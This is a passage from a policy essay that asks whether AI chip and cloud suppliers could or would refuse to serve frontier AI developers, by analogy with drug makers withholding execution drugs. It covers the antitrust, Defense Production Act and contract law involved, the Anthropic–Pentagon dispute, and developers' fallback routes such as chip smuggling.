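Cloud companies also have financial ties to the AI developers they supply. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. In January 2026 it said that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts. If Microsoft cut off OpenAI, it would lose future sales and reduce the value of its stake. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic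 by the end of 2024, and Google also owns part of Anthropic.

Cloud companies are also spending heavily in advance. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that the industry's backlog exceeded $2 trillion and that the five largest hyperscalers would spend nearly $800 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, rising to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Amazon planned to install another two million Nvidia accelerators by mid-2028. A provider that refuses a developer it has built for can look for other tenants, as the owners of B300s did in November, and would probably find them while compute is scarce. Refusing would cost much more in a slump.

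Nvidia's limits on Chinese business fit the inequality rather well. L was large because the US government could punish Nvidia for illegal sales, and P was smaller than the value of the lost orders because other buyers wanted the chips. A refusal to supply an American developer on safety grounds would fit less well. L would not be large if the government wanted the developer to succeed, and Nvidia could not make up the lost orders by selling to other frontier developers if it wanted to reduce frontier training as a whole.

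### Suppliers that build their own models

A supplier that builds its own models may gain when a rival loses access to compute, a benefit that drug makers never had and that the inequality leaves out. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it computing power, and competes with it through the Gemini models. Microsoft and Amazon develop models too. Nvidia makes open models such as Nemotron, and its $29 billion of commitments for cloud services partly support that work. By November, Nvidia had also agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models.

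This makes a refusal hard to interpret. Suppose 10 out of 100 developers are unsafe. A neutral supplier refuses eight of them and, by mistake, five of the 90 safe ones, so about 62 percent of the developers it refuses are unsafe. A supplier that competes with the developers refuses the same eight but finds reasons to refuse 40 safe ones as well, so only 17 percent of those it refuses are unsafe. The public sees a safety announcement in both cases, but the second supplier's refusal is much weaker evidence that a developer is unsafe.

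A supplier could make its reasons for refusing more believable by publishing its conditions in advance, letting an outside auditor decide who meets them, and applying them to its own models. The last step would put its own AI business at risk. Google, for example, would have to slow its own training if Gemini failed to meet the conditions. But if a supplier exempted itself, critics would have good reason to suspect that it was refusing in order to hold back competitors.

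Owning shares in a developer can also make a supplier less willing to refuse it. Google may have less reason to harm Anthropic than a competitor without a stake would, since it would lose money on its shares. An investor may be tempted to overlook a developer's poor safety practices, so a supplier's decision to keep selling is weak evidence that the developer is safe.

Nvidia has another reason to favour wide access. It told shareholders that demand for open models encourages the use of its products, and that restrictions on its support for outside models could hurt its business. This could make it reluctant to remove models from Hugging Face, even though removing one would cost it very little.

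### Who would object to the sale

An execution is a single act with a known date, and many people condemn it outright. Drug companies could also say that prisons were misusing a medicine, without opposing the death penalty itself. Mylan pointed out that its muscle relaxant was "not approved for, labeled for, or marketed for" executions.

Nvidia cannot call frontier AI a misuse of its products, because its best accelerators are made and advertised for training and running large models. It would have to argue instead that some of the work its products are designed for is too dangerous. More than a billion people use AI, and many of them find it useful. Serious researchers disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe and which developers are most to blame.

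Lundbeck had to listen most to doctors, but Nvidia has to listen most to its biggest customers, which are cloud companies and AI developers. A refusal would alarm most of them more than a sale would. They might fear being refused next and buy more chips from Nvidia's competitors.

For now, R is probably small for a supplier of frontier AI. It could rise quickly if investigators traced a disaster to a particular model, especially if they also named the company that rented out the machines. L might also rise if courts began to hold suppliers responsible.

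### Where campaigners applied pressure in autumn 2026

Two prominent efforts that autumn targeted the developers. On 12 November, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. Public Citizen and its co-plaintiffs, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, accuse the companies of developing systems that spread biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google is also a major compute supplier, but the suit concerns the AI it builds. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are not defendants.

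Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave potential investors a reason to pay attention. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

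It makes sense to sue AI developers before their suppliers. Developers decide what to train and which safeguards to use, so a plaintiff can link a harm to their choices more directly than to a chip sale. They can also respond by changing a model or delaying its release, while a chip seller's main option is to stop selling. The campaign against executions took a similar course. Lawyers had fought states in court for decades before Reprieve concentrated on the drug makers, which it did partly because the courts kept ruling for the states. If suits against AI developers also fail, campaigners may turn to the developers' suppliers.

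In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an April 2026 essay in his newsletter *The Real AI*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger argues for removing advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Krueger (2026) names TSMC, ASML, the German lens maker Zeiss, and the mines of Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which he says supply most of the high-quality silicon used for chips. He thinks governments could shut these down fairly easily because most are in the United States or friendly countries.

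Krueger proposes an international agreement with inspections, payments to the companies, and a programme to buy back chips. He does not ask these companies to refuse anyone. He argues that acting early would avoid mass surveillance or even war later, when more people could build dangerous systems with the chips already in circulation. One objection is that hospitals, banks and scientists need computing too. Krueger replies that consumers would mainly lose AI, since phones and laptops have improved little in recent years. That underestimates the disruption, because companies and researchers also use advanced chips for work other than AI.

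*Idea to reduce investment in large training runs*, a narrower proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, also relies on governments, since it suggests pressing for regulation of ASML. One reply said that "some of us are working on exactly this", but warned that the Dutch government controls the company's exports and that Washington has growing power over them.

Microsoft employees came closer to what Reprieve did when they pressed the company to stop serving the Israeli military. They objected to surveillance and war rather than the training of a powerful model, but their campaign shows that cloud companies can face organised pressure over a customer.

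### Would a few suppliers be easier to persuade?

The first argument for targeting suppliers is that there are few of them. More than 30 companies eventually restricted execution drugs, while a single company sells about 86 percent of AI accelerators. If a campaign had an independent 50 percent chance of persuading each firm, it would persuade a single firm half the time, both of two firms a quarter of the time, and all of 30 firms less than once in a billion attempts.

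People who disagree about AI policy accept that the hardware is vulnerable to restriction. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) described compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and its supply chain as extremely concentrated. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* quotes the passage with approval under the heading "Hardware is Easy to Restrict", although its author doubts that safety advocates and supporters of faster AI progress can reach a practical compromise in Congress. But both were discussing what a regulator could control, not whether a company would give up the sales voluntarily.

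Concentration also makes each firm harder to persuade. Reprieve could ask large drug companies to give up a negligible share of their income. A campaign against Nvidia would have far fewer companies to persuade, but it would be asking Nvidia to give up much of its income. A 50% chance of success is therefore far too optimistic for a general refusal, though it might be reasonable for a small demand such as safety audits of the largest customers.

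Investors would have trouble pressuring a company as large as Nvidia by threatening to sell their shares. Unipension sold about $8 million of Lundbeck stock in 2011. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia spent $19.7 billion buying back its own shares, or about $8 million for every ten minutes of trading. A pension fund's sale would not noticeably lower Nvidia's share price, but it could still attract publicity, which was probably the main effect of Unipension's sale on Lundbeck. Large funds that kept their shares and voted together might have more influence.

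Workers may be a better target than shareholders because specialised engineers are harder to replace. Journalists helped Microsoft's protesters by exposing a particular use that broke the company's terms. Employees worried about frontier AI would need a similarly specific complaint, such as that a developer had trained a model after failing an agreed safety test. Managers could act on that more easily than on a general demand to stop supplying AI.

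There are fewer firms to persuade further up the supply chain, but their refusals would be less precise. ASML sells machines to factories that make chips for phones, cars and medical equipment as well as for AI, so it could not refuse one frontier developer without affecting the buyers of all these chips. TSMC could refuse a chip designer's order, but it would not know which developer would eventually use the chips.

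A supplier willing to refuse would still worry about its competitors. If Nvidia alone demanded safety audits, a developer could order more chips from AMD or rent Google's instead. Nvidia would lose sales to less cautious sellers, and frontier training might slow only a little. The EU reduced this problem for drug makers by putting all European exporters under the same rule. Chip and cloud companies would likewise lose fewer sales by refusing if their rivals had to refuse too, but competition law limits what they can agree among themselves.

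## When the law forces, forbids or protects a refusal

A supplier that wants to refuse a customer has to ask whether the government can order it to sell, whether it may act together with its competitors, and whether the customer can sue. Drug makers faced little legal risk on any of these points. Chip and cloud companies face more, because the government has wider powers over goods it needs for national defence and because large AI developers often have long contracts with them.

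### Why no state ordered a drug maker to sell

In January 2011 the attorneys general of 13 states asked the US Justice Department to help them find thiopental, and the department replied that it had none either. In 2014 Ohio legislators considered a bill that would have cancelled contract terms forbidding the sale of drugs for executions. The bill could have let a wholesaler sell despite its promise to a manufacturer, but it could not have forced the manufacturer to supply the drugs. No state appears to have asked a court to order a manufacturer to sell.

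A state that wanted to force a drug maker to supply its executions would have found little law to support it. American companies can generally choose their customers, and no statute obliged drug makers to supply prisons. A state can take private property for public use if it pays for it, so it might have seized pentobarbital from a warehouse within its borders. But it could not seize drugs in another state or make a factory there produce more. Forcing a company to supply prisons could also have led it to stop selling to the state's hospitals. It was easier to buy the drug from a compounding pharmacy and keep the pharmacy's name secret.

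### The Defense Production Act

The federal government can sometimes force a sale. Under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, the president can require a company to accept contracts that serve national defence and to fill them before others. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The Act's definition of national defence includes energy supplies and critical infrastructure, but it is unlikely to cover executions.

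In January 2001 Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush used the Act to keep natural gas flowing to Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility whose suppliers feared it could not pay. Some senators doubted that a utility's debts had much to do with defence, but the episode suggests that a president could make companies supply a private customer they wanted to refuse.

Chip and cloud companies could receive such orders indirectly. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a contractor with a priority order must pass the priority on to its suppliers. If the Pentagon placed a priority order with an AI developer, the developer could pass the priority on to Nvidia or a cloud provider, which would have to accept the work unless an exception applied.

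One exception lets a supplier turn down a buyer that will not accept its regular terms of sale. It is unclear whether a ban on certain uses counts as such a term, or whether the Act can make a company produce something it does not already sell, such as a model retrained without its safeguards. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the government threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic gave the military more freedom than ordinary customers, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see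 how the military used its models and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do for surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

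On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei answered on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.

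The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to switch. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the changeover. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let the government exclude technology suppliers. He did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

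Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under one of the laws go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

The law before Lin concerned the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she read it as covering secret tampering, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The government stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. The day after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

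Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But she stressed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from any company it liked.

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

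Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. He wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

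Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that neighbouring words in the law, such as "sabotage", limited it to deception, and that it did not cover a restriction a contractor had stated openly. Her reading fits the software business better, since nearly every maker changes how its products behave through updates. But the Pentagon's worry was also serious. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail.

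On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

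The designation under the 2018 law stands for now, but Lin has set the other aside. The Pentagon has also been replacing Claude. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the changeover was nearly complete for classified work.

### What the case means for chip and cloud companies

Anthropic refused the government, whereas a chip or cloud company would usually be refusing a private developer. The Pentagon would have no obvious grounds to act under the 2018 law if it did not use that developer's models.

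If the Pentagon did depend on the developer, a cloud company could be in a weaker position than Anthropic. The 2018 law covers hardware and cloud services as well as software. Anthropic could answer that it had no way to switch off a model on a military computer. A cloud company can cut off its customers, and its contracts say so, so officials could more easily argue that it might deny a product's function. A chip seller has less control after delivery, although software updates and monitoring programs might give officials grounds for the same argument.

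Cloud companies are aware of the danger. The headline of *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) shows that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google, voiced concern on the day of the appeals ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

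A blacklisting threat is credible only if the government can do without the supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. The Pentagon has far fewer alternatives to Nvidia, and blacklisting Nvidia could hurt the military as much as the company. The Defense Production Act would suit the government better in Nvidia's case because it would secure the chips.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

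The Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and attempts to monopolise a market. It seldom stops one company from refusing a customer. The government prosecuted the soap maker Colgate for refusing to sell to dealers who undercut its prices. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court sided with Colgate and held that a private company may choose whom it deals with and announce its conditions in advance, unless it is trying to create or keep a monopoly.

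Lundbeck and Pfizer were safe under this rule when they refused to supply prisons. Their contracts limiting resale by distributors were agreements, but courts usually uphold such limits unless they harm competition. Keeping pentobarbital out of executions did not help one drug maker at another's expense.

The exception for monopolies is a greater concern for Nvidia, which has about 86 percent of the accelerator market. It would take a legal risk if it cut off customers for buying from AMD. It could more easily defend refusing to supply a developer that had failed a safety audit, as long as it held developers in which it owned shares to the same standard.

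Competitors that agree to refuse together face much greater legal risk. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at public expense, agreed to take no new cases until their pay went up. The city gave in within weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the lawyers had broken antitrust law. The justices did not excuse a boycott that raised the lawyers' own fees, even though higher pay might well have produced a better defence for their clients.

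The Court has not accepted safety as an excuse either. In 1978 it struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Chip sellers that jointly refused to supply an unsafe developer could say they were not trying to raise prices. But they would still be competitors withholding something the customer needed, and a judge might not believe them.

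They might also cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). From 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, boycotted white-owned shops to demand equal treatment. The shopkeepers sued, and a state judge awarded them $1.25 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award because the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of the boycott. The Washington lawyers relied on this case in 1990 and lost because they stood to gain financially, while the Mississippi boycotters had been seeking civil rights.

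Chip sellers would be somewhere in between, because they would have a public aim but also a commercial interest in who gets computing power. Two other decisions count against them. Also in 1982, the Supreme Court held that dockworkers had broken labour law by refusing to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. In 2022 a federal appeals court let Arkansas require its contractors to promise not to boycott Israel, because it did not consider refusing to buy something to be speech. A state might try a similar clause against companies that refuse to supply AI developers. *Claiborne* is more useful to campaigners than to chip sellers, because campaigners can urge a supplier to stop selling without being its competitors.

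### Why separate decisions are safer

More than 30 drug companies adopted much the same policy, but nobody has shown that they agreed with each other to do so. Courts do not treat similar behaviour alone as proof of an agreement. They look for further evidence, such as a company doing something that would make sense only if its rivals did it too.

Suppose a company values staying out of a sale at 5. By refusing, it would lose 10 if its rival keeps selling, but only 3 if the rival refuses too. It will refuse only if it expects the rival to do the same, so two refusals in the same week would look suspicious. If it would lose only 0.1 whatever the rival does, it has its own reason to refuse. Drug makers were in the second position and decided over several years. Nvidia and AMD would be closer to the first if they refused a large developer.

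A campaigner can add to the antitrust risk by carrying messages between companies. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors, in letters that named all eight. When the distributors complied, the Supreme Court inferred that they had agreed with one another. Reprieve told drug makers that others were restricting sales, but those policies were largely public. A campaigner who privately told Nvidia that AMD would refuse if Nvidia did would run a greater risk.

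Companies have lawful ways to act together. They can jointly lobby for a rule that requires all of them to refuse, even if the rule would benefit them. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, which give them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The government could try the same approach to get chip sellers to apply a common safety standard, if it could connect the standard to national defence.

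### Nvidia's financing programme

Nvidia's restrictions on its customers raise a separate antitrust problem. The clearest example is its August 2026 financing programme, in which Nvidia guaranteed cloud companies' revenue and their tenants reportedly needed its approval. The terms worried some Nvidia staff. Nvidia denied a report that it had paused the programme, but the denial does not settle whether the terms were lawful.

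A guarantor has a good reason to vet tenants, because it must pay the rent if they don't. But Nvidia could also use vetting to steer scarce chips towards developers it has invested in, or away from developers that also buy from its rivals. A judge would weigh the harm to competition against the business reason, and Nvidia's market share would make harm easier to prove. Nvidia could defend a published standard for all developers more easily than case-by-case approval.

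### Can a cut-off customer sue?

No prison appears to have sued a manufacturer for refusing to sell. Prisons bought a few vials at a time, usually through an intermediary, and had no contract promising them more. Instead, companies such as McKesson and Alvogen sued states to stop them from using drugs already delivered.

An AI developer that Nvidia turns away before accepting its order is in much the same position as a prison. If Nvidia cancels an order it has already accepted, or a cloud company ends a lease early, the developer can usually claim the extra cost of going elsewhere. For rented chips, the claim is

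D = (r − c) × N × t

where c is the hourly price in the contract, r the price of a replacement, N the number of chips and t the hours left. A developer paying $6 an hour for 40,000 chips that had to pay $7.19 elsewhere could claim about $103 million for the last 90 days of a lease. It might lose far more if it found no replacement and released its model late, but cloud contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap damages at what the customer has recently paid.

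Courts normally award money rather than order a company to keep supplying, but they sometimes make an exception when the buyer cannot find a substitute. In 1975 a federal appeals court ordered Amoco to keep supplying propane to Laclede Gas, a Missouri utility, because Laclede probably could not have found another long-term contract like it. A developer that lost 40,000 accelerators during a shortage could make the same argument, so the scarcity that makes a refusal effective also makes a court more likely to undo it.

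Whether a provider can cut off a customer immediately depends largely on the suspension clause in their contract. Parler argued in 2021 that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix its breaches. Judge Barbara Rothstein noted that Amazon's standard terms also let it suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules, and that Parler had not denied breaking them. Even without a breach, those terms let Amazon close an account with 30 days' notice.

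Frontier developers can negotiate better protection than Parler had, and they would probably resist a clause that let a supplier cut them off whenever it felt uneasy. A supplier that wants the option to cut off a developer should agree on a specific trigger before signing, such as a failed audit by a named outside body. It also has to choose a notice period. Thirty days would give hospitals and schools time to find another service, but also give the developer time to copy its model.

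A seller that breaks a supply contract has a stronger defence if it was obeying a government order than if it was acting on conscience. Commercial law generally excuses a seller that cannot deliver because it is obeying a new regulation, and many contracts say the same. A cloud company could use this defence if it cut off a Chinese customer because it could not get a licence under the November 2026 export rule. If it cut off a developer because it objected to the developer's safety record, it would need a contract clause allowing it to do so.

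### Conscience or veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. States had made much the same complaint about drug makers. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a milder version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to one that stays in a critical role while reserving control over lawful military uses.

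Anthropic answered that it had tried to limit what it sold, not what the military did. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move away from Anthropic. Similarly, an anaesthetist who won't take part in an execution has not overruled the legislature, because the state can look for someone else. But Anthropic would have preferred to keep supplying the Pentagon on its own terms, and Thayer is right that an army may reasonably reject a supplier that insists on them. That is a reason to end the contract, but it does not justify stopping other companies from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, an order the government no longer defends.

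Whether a refusal amounts to a veto depends mostly on whether the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth said he could go elsewhere. After 2016, prisons could not buy execution drugs from any approved manufacturer, but they could still turn to pharmacies or use firing squads. A refusal by Nvidia could leave a developer with no good alternative. The company would then be making something close to a public decision, though voters cannot remove its chief executive, so it would owe the public a fuller explanation than a small supplier would.

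The appeal to elected government is weaker when the customer is a private developer. Congress has left developers to decide which models to train, and chip and cloud companies to choose their customers. Legislators could guarantee developers access to computing power by imposing a duty to serve, like the one on railways and electricity companies. Until they do, a supplier that refuses openly and keeps to its contracts is using the same freedom as the developer.

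## How AI developers could carry on after a cut-off

An AI developer that lost a supplier, and could not get a judge to restore the supply, would look for other ways to keep training models. States looked for other ways to carry out executions when they lost their drugs, and most of what they tried has a counterpart in computing.

| What states did | What a developer could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
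| Changed to another drug | Buy another make of chip | Few makers and long waits |
| Went to compounding pharmacies | Rent from smaller or foreign cloud companies | Few have enough machines |
| Imported drugs or misled sellers | Buy smuggled or diverted chips | Price and quantity |
| Retested old doses | Keep using old chips | Rivals get newer ones |
| Adopted nitrogen or the firing squad | Use more efficient methods or open weights | Takes time, or means starting from a weaker model |

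The federal government has also considered making its own pentobarbital, much as China is trying to make its own AI chips.

China offers the best evidence of how well these options work. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, so Chinese developers have had four years to find alternatives. A chip maker's voluntary refusal would probably let more chips through than export controls do, because people who break export controls can go to prison, whereas a reseller that ignored Nvidia's wishes would usually break only a contract. But no single developer could pay for a domestic chip industry, as the Chinese government can.

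### Other sellers and rented machines

A developer that Nvidia refused could order chips from AMD or rent Google's chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, more than 50 times what a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs. But Google competes with the developers that might want its TPUs, and a developer would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

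Even a willing seller may not be able to deliver soon. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new orders for Nvidia's B300 took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive in November 2026. If other makers' delivery times are similar, changing supplier would delay a developer by six to nine months, unless it could rent machines that were already running.

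Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five refused a developer, it would have to look for compute in the remaining 29 percent, part of which belongs to rival developers.

Chinese companies found much of their data centre space in Southeast Asia. They dominated the rental market there until the US rule of November 2026, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). Malaysia then told 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the rule. It would be unlikely to do the same for one company's policy, so a developer refused only by a private supplier could probably still rent abroad.

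B300 rental prices fell by 7 percent in the month around the new rule, but the rule cannot explain all of the fall. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that prices had begun to slip in October. Even after the fall, they were still 58 percent higher than a year earlier.

In China, by contrast, the price of renting a B300 rose nearly 10 percent after mid-November, according to 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, an article relaying Hong Kong press reports. This is further evidence that the restrictions moved compute from Chinese developers to others more than they reduced the total.

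### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are expensive. A B300 system costs about $550,000 from the factory in the United States, according to *倒卖B300* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志. In early November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price at $2.8 million, about five times as much. Later that month, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) found prices of up to $3.4 million.

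Most of this increase came before the November rule. Sellers in Shenzhen asked for 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April and more than 17 million by 10 October. Many of them had nothing to sell. The magazine followed one broker who went to a hotel where the owner of some B300s was supposedly staying. He found 40 or 50 people waiting there, all middlemen like himself, and after two months he had not arranged a sale. Nebraska similarly paid for thiopental that never arrived.

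Indiana paid 30 times the hospital price for pentobarbital, so a fivefold markup may not sound prohibitive. But chips make up a much larger share of a frontier developer's costs than drugs do of an execution's. If they are half the cost of training a model, a fivefold price triples the total:

1 + 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 3

The largest known smuggling case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, a manager and a contractor with conspiring to send servers to China. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be the final user. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in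 April and May 2025. News reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors say the group deceived Super Micro's own compliance staff with false documents and non-working replicas of the servers. If so, an audit that only counts servers in a warehouse is a weak control, and a signal from the chip itself would be harder to fake.

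Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers reached this figure in two ways. They added up alleged diversions, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. They also multiplied the likely number of black-market vendors in China by the number of chips each one sold. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The researchers thought it was about a quarter, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

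Customs records are also consistent with large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, so Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, is fair from the company's position. But the same chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger Chinese total of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including access to Western cloud companies, which would lower the smuggled share to a quarter. The smuggled chips also roughly equalled what xAI, a single American developer, had at the time, and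 many Chinese buyers had to share them.

### Why small leaks matter less for chips

One pharmacist can fill a prison's order for a few grams of pentobarbital, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 38,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, those chips alone would draw about 25 megawatts, as much as some 20,000 American homes. They also need cooling, fast connections and staff to replace failed parts.

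Many of the Chinese vendors that reporters found in 2024 sold a few dozen chips a month. At 50 a month, one of them would take 63 years to supply 38,000. The biggest order that any vendor described to the *New York Times* was for 2,000 chips, so a developer would need 19 like it. Suppose investigators have a 10 percent chance of discovering each order, independently of the others. The chance that all 19 escape notice is

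0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14

A prison making a single purchase would escape detection 90 percent of the time. Having many possible sellers helped prisons because they needed only one to agree. A developer that relies on small sellers has to make many deals without being noticed.

This protection fails if one front company can place very large orders. Epoch AI estimates that the servers in the Super Micro case held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. A developer that received all of them could carry out nearly four such training runs at once. A chip seller that wants to enforce a refusal should therefore focus mainly on checking its biggest customers, and can largely ignore a dealer with a dozen chips.

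### Homemade chips

China has tried hardest to replace American chips with its own. Huawei is its leading chip designer, and SMIC is its main manufacturer of advanced chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

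SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, is more optimistic. It conservatively estimates that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all its capacity for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year. The two forecasts mostly measure different things. SemiAnalysis counts bare processors, while Epoch AI counts the computing power of finished chips, which also need fast memory. The memory seems harder for China to replace than the processors.

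A developer is unlikely to be able to replace the lost computing power with homemade chips within a few years, even with a large country's support. An American developer could design its own chips, but it would still need a manufacturer such as TSMC, which could also refuse to supply it.

Over time, refusals help create competitors. According to 方, Reuters has reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips. Drug makers did not face this risk, because prisons that switched to nitrogen did not start competing with them to sell sedatives to hospitals. Nvidia could lose customers permanently, which gives it another reason not to refuse and may weaken any later threat to cut off supply.

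### Chips already installed

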